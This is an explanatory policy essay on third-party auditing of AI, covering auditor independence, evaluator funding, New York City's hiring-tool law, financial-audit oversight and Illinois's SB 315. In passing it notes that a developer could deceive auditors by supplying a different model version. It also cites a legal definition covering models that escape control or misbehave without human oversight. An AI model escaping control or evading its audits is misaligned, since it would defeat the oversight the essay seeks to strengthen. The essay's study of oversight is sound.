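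Cooperation helps because the people who built a tool often know where its problems are and can give auditors access to it. But a company can steer the audit towards questions it expects to answer well. An audit might show that a hiring tool scores men and women alike without testing whether the scores predict job performance. The auditor could report every finding honestly and still leave buyers with a false impression. Having a second team repeat the same tests wouldn't fix this, so someone other than the company needs to set the questions.

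The largest existing scheme, under Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act, has a similar weakness because each company chooses and pays its auditor. The law requires very large platforms and search engines to have an independent audit every year. It bans fees that depend on the result. For a year before and after the audit, the auditor can't sell the company other services related to the matters it audits. An auditor also can't audit the same company for more than ten years in a row.

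The limits on side business address a real problem, but over ten years an auditor can still have a lot of money at stake. In the model, an auditor who made $50,000 a year and had nine years left would stand to lose $450,000.

In *The DSA's Delegated Acts should strengthen a diverse auditing ecosystem* (2023), AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics warned that auditors might go easy on platforms to keep lucrative contracts. They also objected that the draft rules left platforms to check whether their auditors were independent and competent, whereas regulators vet researchers who ask for internal data. They expected large consulting firms to get most of the work and doubted that these firms knew enough about human rights.

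Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024), in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, also expected traditional auditing firms to dominate. They feared that standard procedures, subcontracting and tight deadlines would crowd out the more ambitious methods academics had developed.

These were predictions, and they don't show that any particular audit was dishonest. A large firm could even be more independent than a small one, because it can afford to lose a client. But Arthur Andersen was a large firm, and it still feared losing Enron, which paid it consulting fees as well as audit fees.

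The White House has given frontier developers until the end of the year to hire outside auditors, but here too the companies choose the auditor, so the auditor will still have an incentive to please the client.

### Evaluators who work without pay

METR avoids some of these problems because most of its funding comes from donations. It lists foundations, individuals and the UK's AI Security Institute among its funders, and AI companies give it free access to their models. But an evaluator can still depend on a company that doesn't pay it. For METR's evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026), Anthropic paid nothing but could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

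In the model, V would stand for future access instead of future fees. A group that exists to study the most advanced AI models has a lot to lose if a developer stops inviting it, even if it loses no money.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations including METR and Transluce, published a standard called AEF-1 in December 2025 to set common rules on independence, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. Under AEF-1, the company that provides the system must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator. The evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest, including any shares a competitor owns in it. A checklist also asks whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the company or a direct competitor.

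*Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter published by the AI Evaluator Forum in September 2026, sets stricter conditions for evaluators who work inside frontier developers. The letter says developers should not own or govern these evaluators, do other significant business with them or make any reward depend on their findings. The evaluators should have full editorial control, except for limited redactions, and funding they can expect to continue after an unflattering report. The signatories include Daniel Ho, a co-author of the 2022 paper, and Joy Buolamwini, who led *Gender Shades*.

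### Criticism of AEF-1

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman thinks the field is much less independent than these rules suggest. His *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) traces many of the Forum's members to a small network of donors concerned with AI's existential risks, and to people who move between evaluators, charities and AI companies. For example, Rajiv Dattani sits on METR's board and was a founding adviser to Transluce. He also co-founded an AI insurance company, according to the open letter's signatory list.

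People involved in the Forum responded by pointing Bak-Coleman to AEF-1. A second essay, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), then criticised the standard itself. The table lists some of the gaps it identifies, with possible remedies.

| Gap in AEF-1 | Bak-Coleman's example or concern | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Recent jobs | A contributor to METR's *Frontier Risk Report* had recently left OpenAI, one of the companies it covered | Disclose ties from the past four years, as the scientific journal *PNAS* requires |
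| Job offers | A member of METR's team assessing Anthropic was in talks about a job there | Disclose the talks and leave the team |
| Competitors | Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire now assesses OpenAI | Apply the same limits on control to competitors as to the company itself |
| Donors | An evaluator's donors may have undisclosed stakes in AI companies | Publish large donors' relevant investments |
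| Future access | An evaluator may fear that criticism will end its invitations | Give evaluators a legal right of access |

The criticism of the checklist is convincing. The METR team could correctly answer "no" when asked about simultaneous employment, even though one member hoped to work for the company the team was assessing. METR did disclose the talks, which is how Bak-Coleman learned of them. But the checklist alone would have misled readers, and a less careful evaluator might have disclosed nothing more.

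The Goodfire example is weaker. The public announcements don't show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire or still owns the shares. If it does still own them, the risk also differs from the usual one, because Goodfire might be too harsh on OpenAI.

Bak-Coleman goes further and calls the evaluations "clearly captured", meaning that the companies effectively control them. The examples show conflicts of interest, but not that anyone changed a finding. METR has also publicly criticised how Anthropic described its research speed-up, and a captured evaluator would have had good reason not to do that.

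The Forum's open letter accepts that its conditions are incomplete and calls for stronger ones. One argument against very strict rules is that many people with the right skills have worked at AI companies, so banning former employees could leave few qualified evaluators. Requiring disclosure of past jobs wouldn't have this drawback, and evaluators could keep people who recently left a company off audits of it. Fear of losing future access is harder to fix because disclosure doesn't remove it. As long as access depends on a company's invitation, even an evaluator with no financial ties has a reason to soften its criticism.

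### Who could pay for public-interest audits

Public-interest groups have an additional problem because they often investigate companies that would never hire them. Companies, governments, charities and insurers could all provide funding, but each could also discourage certain findings.

| Source of money | Main advantage | How it could discourage criticism |
|---|---|---|
| The audited company | It can pay for regular audits | It can end the contract |
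| A levy on the industry | Steady income that doesn't depend on one company | Companies can lobby to cut the levy or influence how the money is shared out |
| A government grant | It can support work with no commercial customer | Officials can cut funding after criticism of their own systems |
| Philanthropy | It can support new groups and unpopular subjects quickly | Donors can change their priorities or protect their investments |
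| An insurer | It loses money if it misjudges a risk it insures | It can keep findings private and ignore harms that never lead to claims |

Money from the audited company is the hardest to reconcile with a group's independence. Suppose a group has a budget of $2 million and gets $800,000 of it from one developer. If it published a critical report, it could lose 40% of its income and several jobs. The staff would know this without any threat from the developer. The settlement in which Facebook gave fair-housing groups advertising credit and training money was safer in one respect, because Facebook had promised the money in a legal agreement. But a group that hoped for more afterwards would face the same pressure.

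An insurer that covers a chatbot maker against lawsuits has a better reason to want the truth, because it will pay the claims if an auditor misses a dangerous fault. But a job applicant who never learns that a tool rejected them unfairly can't sue, so an insurer has little reason to pay anyone to look for that unfairness. Insurers might fund good technical audits for expensive, visible failures, but they would be a poor source of money for groups that look for hidden discrimination.

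Government grants can pay for that work, and the AI Security Institute has supported METR, an outside evaluator. But a group that tests a city's welfare-fraud model might not want that city's money. A national research council that awarded multi-year grants would be a safer source of funding than the department whose software the group was testing.

Philanthropy already supports much of the field, and donors can back a new group without waiting for a law. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls such support "unpredictable and insufficient" and proposes that frontier developers pay into a common fund. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would convene its founding members and provide the first money. A common fund would make auditors less dependent on any one developer. But if the industry also controlled the fund, auditors might still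 avoid questions that could embarrass all the developers, such as whether their safety tests work.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body that would both accredit and fund evaluators. It overstates the problem when it says that safety claims rely entirely on tests by the companies or by vendors they select, since the UK AI Security Institute also tests models. But it is right that someone other than the companies should distribute the money. If one body controlled both accreditation and funding, an evaluator that fell out with it could lose its accreditation and its income together.

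A compulsory levy seems the best long-term source of funding for public-interest groups. AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics suggested using part of the supervisory fees that large platforms already pay under the Digital Services Act. Those fees can't exceed 0.05% of a company's annual worldwide profit, so a company that makes a loss pays nothing. Many AI developers lose money, so a levy on them would work better if it were based on revenue.

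An annual fee of $4,000 on each of the 5,000 hiring and lending tools in the earlier example would raise $20 million a year, which could support ten groups with budgets of $2 million each. This would not pay for an audit of every tool, since each audit would cost about $125,000 under the earlier assumptions, but it would let the groups choose some targets themselves and repeat important tests.

Grants from the levy could run for five years, so that a group wouldn't risk next year's salaries by publishing one critical report. Companies and officials whose systems the groups might test should have no vote on who gets the money. The groups should also be free to publish without the funder's approval. Philanthropy could still support groups that the levy's trustees overlooked. Limiting the share of a group's income that came from any one donor would make it easier for the group to manage without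 that donor.

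## Supervising auditors and acting on what they find

Even a well-paid, independent private auditor can't do everything a public inspector can. If the auditor finds that a hiring tool rejects too many women, it can't fine the company or order the company to withdraw the tool. If the auditor reports that the tool is fair, somebody may still need to check that the auditor ran the test properly.

### The work left for government

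An agency that relies on private auditors still has to set the standard they apply, such as how large a gap between men's and women's scores counts as a fault. Otherwise, companies can choose an auditor with a lenient standard. The agency also has to repeat some audits, discipline auditors who do poor work, read the audit reports and make companies fix serious faults. A professional body could write the standards and discipline its members, but only the state can fine a company or ban its product.

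The table estimates the staff an agency would need if private auditors checked all 5,000 hiring and lending tools from the earlier example once a year. All figures are illustrative. A re-check takes 30 staff-days, compared with 100 for a full public inspection, because the auditor has already assembled the records and designed the test.

| Task | Assumption | Staff-days a year |
|---|---|---|
| Setting standards | Ten people working full time | 2,000 |
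| Reading reports | 5,000 reports, half a day each | 2,500 |
| Re-checking audits | 5% of audits (250), 30 days each | 7,500 |
| Disciplining auditors | 20 cases, 50 days each | 1,000 |
| Enforcing against companies | 100 cases, 40 days each | 4,000 |
| Total | | 17,000 |

If each employee works 200 days a year, the agency would need 85 people to supervise auditors, compared with 2,500 to inspect every tool itself. The 85 would cost about $21 million a year. Most of the work would shift to private auditors, who would need about 2,000 people to get the records, run the tests and write up the findings.

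Re-checking 5% of audits is much more likely to catch a firm that cheats often than one that cheats occasionally. If a firm fakes one audit a year, the agency has a 5% chance of repeating it, but if the firm fakes ten, the chance of repeating at least one rises to 40%. Re-checking 20% of audits, the share of readings that the Gujarat researchers repeated, would take 150 people for the re-checks alone. The agency could get more from fewer re-checks by choosing some audits at random and others because their results look suspicious.

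Delegation saves proportionately less on frontier models. If the agency repeated the tests on four of the 20 models each year, at 960 staff-days per model, it would need about 19 testers, roughly a sixth of the 120 inspectors needed to audit all 20. A government that had hired those testers might reasonably decide to do more of the audits itself.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City delegated the audits of hiring tools and found the remaining work difficult. The City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* was the first law in the world to require companies to conduct and publish bias audits of commercial AI products, according to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of employers' responses to the law. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it on 5 July 2023.

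Under the law, an employer can't use an automated employment decision tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. Candidates can ask to be assessed another way, but the city's rules don't require the employer to agree. The employer chooses and pays the auditor, and the city doesn't accredit auditors.

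The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, race and ethnicity. It works like the ratio in the Upstart monitorship, except that each group's selection rate is always divided by that of the group the tool selects most often. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Local Law 144 requires the employer to publish the ratio but lets it keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply. The audit also doesn't have to cover age or disability, two of the grounds on which Derek Mobley is suing Workday.

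Whether New York City's AI hiring law applies depends on how much weight the employer gives the tool. According to a guide by the law firm DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the law covers employers that rely only on the tool's output, give it more weight than any other criterion, or use it to overrule a different conclusion. If a score counts for 40% of a decision and a recruiter's opinion counts for 60%, the employer could argue that the law doesn't apply, even though the score might determine who gets an interview.

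### How few employers posted audits

Soon after enforcement began, Fleischer-Black's *NYC AI Audit Law* reported finding only five companies' audit results. For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators then searched for the audits and notices of 391 employers and found 18 audits and 13 notices.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such a tool, and others may have decided that theirs fell outside the definition. The researchers coined the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can't tell whether an employer that published no audit broke the law. Nearly all the audits they found reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers with worse results also had more reason not to publish them.

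For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners. Auditors described clients who paid for an audit and then decided not to publish it. They also struggled to get data from employers and from the companies that sell the tools, and people in the field disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor. The researchers concluded that industry lobbying had narrowed the law's definition of a covered tool so far that most companies considered theirs exempt. The interviews show that some employers with no published audit had in fact been audited, but sixteen interviews can't show how often employers withheld bad results.

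### The State Comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the law's first two years that judged the city's enforcement "ineffective". The Comptroller's staff posed as members of the public and called the city's 311 helpline to complain about hiring tools. According to DLA Piper, 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer that had allegedly broken the law.

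DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find violations, but it received very few and had not looked into why. Misdirected calls are one likely reason. Another is that an employer who wrongly decides that the law doesn't apply will probably not tell candidates about the tool, so the candidates won't know they have grounds to complain.

The agency had also reviewed 32 companies that had posted audits, and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving issues such as the auditor's independence, the data and how companies had posted the results. No court had confirmed any of them. But the sample probably made employers as a whole look more compliant than they were, because it included only companies that had posted audits.

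DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and lacked the resources to go far beyond handling complaints. The first point is weak because the agency had hardly looked for violations. DCWP fully accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and agreed to train staff, track complaints and ask for demonstrations of tools. But Timko and Schmidt report that it declined to research the lack of complaints, to set up a process for finding violations that no one had complained about, or to fully investigate the potential violations in the audit.

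### Faults in the law and in its enforcement

Some of these failures came from the law and the city's rules, while others came from the agency.

| Problem | Source | What could fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Employers decide for themselves whether a tool is covered | Law and rules | A broader definition, and a duty to report every hiring tool |
| Employers can keep using a tool with a poor result | Law | A duty to fix the tool or justify the result |
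| Results are scattered across employers' websites | Law | A central register |
| Complaints go to the wrong office | Agency | Better instructions and training |
| Reviewers miss problems in published audits | Agency | Technical help and a set procedure |
| Few candidates complain | Both | Clearer notices, and inspections that don't depend on complaints |

More staff would help with the last three problems but not the first three. With 100 extra inspectors, DCWP could find many more employers with missing audits, but Local Law 144 would still let an employer use a tool with an impact ratio of 0.5.

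A shortage of experts also doesn't fully explain the agency's mistakes. The city's Office of Technology and Innovation could have helped review the audits, and DCWP had its own enforcement workbook, but the Comptroller found that DCWP consulted neither when it judged the 32 companies. That failure was easy to fix, unlike the lack of specialists that Raji and colleagues worried about.

New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how hiring tools and other algorithms affect employees. The city's record of which AI tools its own agencies use also depends on self-reporting, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026).

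### Inspecting the auditors of company accounts

The United States has a much stronger system for supervising financial auditors. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created after Enron's collapse, registers firms that audit public companies, writes auditing standards, inspects the firms and can fine or ban them. Each year it inspects every firm with more than 100 such clients, and it inspects most others at least once every three years. Its inspectors pick some of a firm's audits, read the files and question the people who did the work.

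There is good evidence that PCAOB inspections improve audits. In *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (2016), Phillip Lamoreaux compared auditors of foreign companies listed on American stock exchanges. Some worked in countries that let the PCAOB inspect them, and others worked in countries that refused. The auditors who faced inspection more often warned that a client might go out of business and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating their profits. These measures are indirect, since a warning can be mistaken, but all three are consistent with better audits.

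Inspection also changed which firms did the audits. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox found in 2011 that more than 600 small audit firms had left the market after the reforms. On average, those firms had worse records than the ones that stayed, and their former clients got stricter audits from the replacements. A similar effect among AI auditors would remove some bad ones, but losing 600 firms would do more harm in a field this short of experts, and a small non-profit might leave because of the paperwork.

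The PCAOB has had failures of its own. Current and former employees of the board gave KPMG, one of the largest accounting firms, confidential lists of the audits it planned to inspect. KPMG staff then reviewed and altered some of the files for those audits. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. Re-checks deter poor work only if auditors can't predict which audits the inspectors will choose.

Supervising auditors can take a large staff. Fathom's *Congressional Briefing* describes an event where Miles Brundage, who leads the audit standards group AVERI, said the PCAOB has about 800 staff, probably more than the total number of people working in AI assurance. A frontier AI regulator would not necessarily need as many, because it might oversee the auditors of only five companies, while the PCAOB oversees the auditors of thousands.

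### The PIP breast implant fraud

European regulators learned from the French breast-implant maker Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) how weak supervision can fail. From about 2001, PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical silicone it had declared. At least 300,000 women worldwide received PIP implants.

EU law required a state-approved notified body to certify the implants before PIP could sell them. PIP chose the German company TÜV Rheinland, which checked the design documents and visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008. TÜV Rheinland announced the visits in advance, so PIP had time to hide the industrial silicone. It did not test the implants or examine PIP's purchasing records. French regulators discovered the fraud when they inspected the factory in March 2010, after surgeons reported that unusually many implants were rupturing.

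The rules were partly to blame. In 2017 the EU's highest court held that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test products or examine business records, though it had to investigate if it saw signs of a problem. A certifier could therefore fulfill its normal legal duties and still miss the fraud. An AI company could similarly deceive an auditor by supplying a different version of a model from the one its customers use.

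In 2013, teams from the European Commission and other EU member states began to help assess notified bodies, so a country could no longer approve a lax one without outside scrutiny. The Medical Devices Regulation of 2017 requires surprise audits of manufacturers at least once every five years, along with tests of product samples.

The stricter system also caused delays. When the regulation took effect in May 2021, only about 20 notified bodies had approval under it, far fewer than under the old rules. The EU later gave many manufacturers until 2027 or 2028 to get new certificates. Supervisors of AI auditors might avoid similar delays by applying strict rules to the most dangerous systems first, and by approving enough auditors before the rules take effect.

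### After an audit finds a fault

Miranda Bogen, who founded the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, argues that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools" (Broadband Breakfast, *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, 2026). She co-wrote outside research on Facebook's advertising while at Upturn and later led work on responsible AI at Meta.

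If an auditor finds that a hiring tool marks down mothers for career breaks, the most useful first step is to fix the tool. The company could get 30 days to do this, after which the auditor would repeat the whole test, because fixing one bias can create another. The fix would help future applicants but not those the tool had already rejected, so the company might also have to score them again and invite some to interview.

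The auditor should report a fault to a regulator if the company misses the deadline for fixing it, or immediately if the fault could kill someone. This duty has to be in the law or the audit contract, because confidentiality terms may otherwise stop the auditor from reporting its own client.

Publication puts pressure on companies that care about their reputation. The companies named in *Gender Shades* improved their face analysis products within months. But readers may not act on what they see, and evidence from restaurants gives reason not to rely on publicity. In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display hygiene grades. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie found in 2003 that hospital admissions for food-borne illness had fallen by about 20%. When Daniel Ho and two colleagues re-examined the data in 2019, they found that a salmonella outbreak had raised the earlier figures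 and that there was no convincing evidence the grades had caused the fall.

Job applicants are even less able than diners to act on a published audit, because someone who needs work can't easily avoid every employer with a biased tool. *Null Compliance* also found that Local Law 144's audits gave limited benefit to ordinary job seekers because they were hard to find and use.

Raji and colleagues proposed a public register of audit results, which would make them easier to find. An entry for a hiring tool could list the version tested, the auditor, the test used, the main results and whether the company had fixed any faults. The register could also solve New York's problem of null compliance if employers without a covered tool had to file a short statement explaining why. Anyone could then see that an employer with an empty entry was in violation, and DCWP could check a sample of the statements.

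### The case for limited disclosure

Some findings are dangerous to publish in full. A report that explains how to get a chatbot to assist with a cyberattack could help attackers until the developer fixes the flaw. Reports can also contain trade secrets or private information about applicants. As with legal privilege, some secrecy may make companies more candid with auditors.

As a compromise, the PCAOB publishes the faults it finds in individual audits but keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls private for 12 months. If the firm fixes the problems in that time, the criticisms stay private. This gives firms a strong reason to act quickly and allows inspectors to be frank.

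The secrecy has drawbacks. The PCAOB doesn't name the client whose audit was faulty, so an investor who reads the report can't tell whether to distrust a particular company's accounts. Keeping findings secret also prevents other experts from spotting an auditor's mistakes and leaves people who were harmed without evidence. If a hiring tool wrongly rejected 1,000 women and its maker fixed it privately within a year, the women might never find out.

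The reasons for secrecy apply to some details much more than others. A register could show that a model failed a cyberattack test without giving the method, and could name a biased hiring tool without revealing its code. Withholding details of a security flaw for 90 days might be enough, while private data should not be published at all. None of these reasons justifies withholding the full report from the regulator, which can protect confidential material and needs the evidence to enforce the law.

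### Illinois's SB 315

On 7 July 2026 the governor of Illinois, JB Pritzker, signed SB 315, the first American law to require outside audits of large frontier developers. It passed the state senate by 52 votes to five and the house by 110 to none, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The audit requirement begins on 1 January 2028 and covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

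These companies must publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and then follow it. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one of contributing to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve certain weapons, serious misconduct by a model with no meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes control. Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the enacted text, sets these duties for the audit:

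| Duty | Requirement | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Audit | An outside auditor checks compliance every year | The developer chooses and pays the auditor |
| Competence and independence | The auditor must show competence, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other | No accreditation or registration |
| Access | The auditor sees all materials reasonably necessary, without redactions | The developer may restrict note-taking and copying, and require work on its premises |
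| Report | It covers compliance, significant deviations, internal controls, methods and conflicts of interest | No duty to adopt the recommendations |
| Retention | The developer keeps the full report while a model is deployed and for five more years | The developer holds the full copy |
| Publication | The developer publishes a summary and a redacted report within 30 days | It may redact for reasons such as trade secrets and security, but must describe and justify the redactions where it safely can |

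The access rules improve considerably on voluntary arrangements, because the developer can't refuse the auditor relevant material. But the state sees less than the auditor. The developer sends the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency the redacted report, and the version they can see on request may be redacted too. The attorney general might get the full report in a lawsuit, but would first need enough evidence to know that suing was worthwhile.

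A developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework can be fined as much as $1 million the first time and $3 million for each later violation. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.2% of that revenue. Only the attorney general can sue under the law.

*Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a guide by the law firm Latham & Watkins, predicts a shortage of qualified auditors. Financial auditors may not understand AI safety, and safety researchers may have little formal auditing experience. The law also requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards, but no settled standards exist for auditing frontier developers.

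### Whether SB 315 could work

CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (Bogen and two co-authors, September 2026) offers a useful way to judge such laws. It warns that a badly designed scheme could overlook the most important ways AI causes harm, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. It says Local Law 144's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

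SB 315 only partly prevents audits from overlooking important risks. Its frameworks must cover the risks of using models inside the company, which an audit of finished products would miss. But the auditor mainly checks whether the developer complied with the law and did what it promised. If a developer promised in its framework to spend a single day testing for cyberattack risks and did so, the auditor could report that it had kept its promise.

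*The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, a LessWrong essay about New York's frontier AI law, argues that outsiders should not only check compliance but also repeat the developer's tests of what its models can do, attack the safeguards, and judge whether the framework is adequate. SB 315 doesn't clearly require any of these three additional steps. But it bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so an auditor who took that rule seriously might repeat some of those tests.

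Auditors would find it hard to judge whether a framework is adequate, partly because of the weak tests that Cotra criticised and partly because experts disagree about which risks matter most, as CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) points out. The questions in a compliance audit have fairly clear answers, but the public may read a good compliance report as proof that a model is safe.

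The law doesn't address most everyday harms. A hiring tool that unfairly rejected 100,000 people would not meet its definition of a catastrophic risk. A law can reasonably concentrate on catastrophes, but Illinois can't count these audits as protection for job applicants. CDT similarly criticizes industry proposals, saying they mostly target catastrophic risks and may miss civil rights harms.

How the state uses the audit reports will determine whether SB 315 protects companies more than the public. The law doesn't treat a good audit as a defence against lawsuits, which removes one reason to look for a lenient auditor. But the developer picks the auditor and still has a reason to prefer a lenient one, because an audit that finds a serious breach could lead to a penalty. The law doesn't require the state to repeat audits, and it has no procedure for disciplining an auditor who does poor work.

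The state can pay for both by charging developers the cost of administering the law. Suppose five developers each commission an audit that takes 200 staff-days. One full-time inspector could repeat one of these audits each year, chosen at random, which would match the 20% rate used in Gujarat. Legislators would need to let the inspector see the full report and the evidence behind it.
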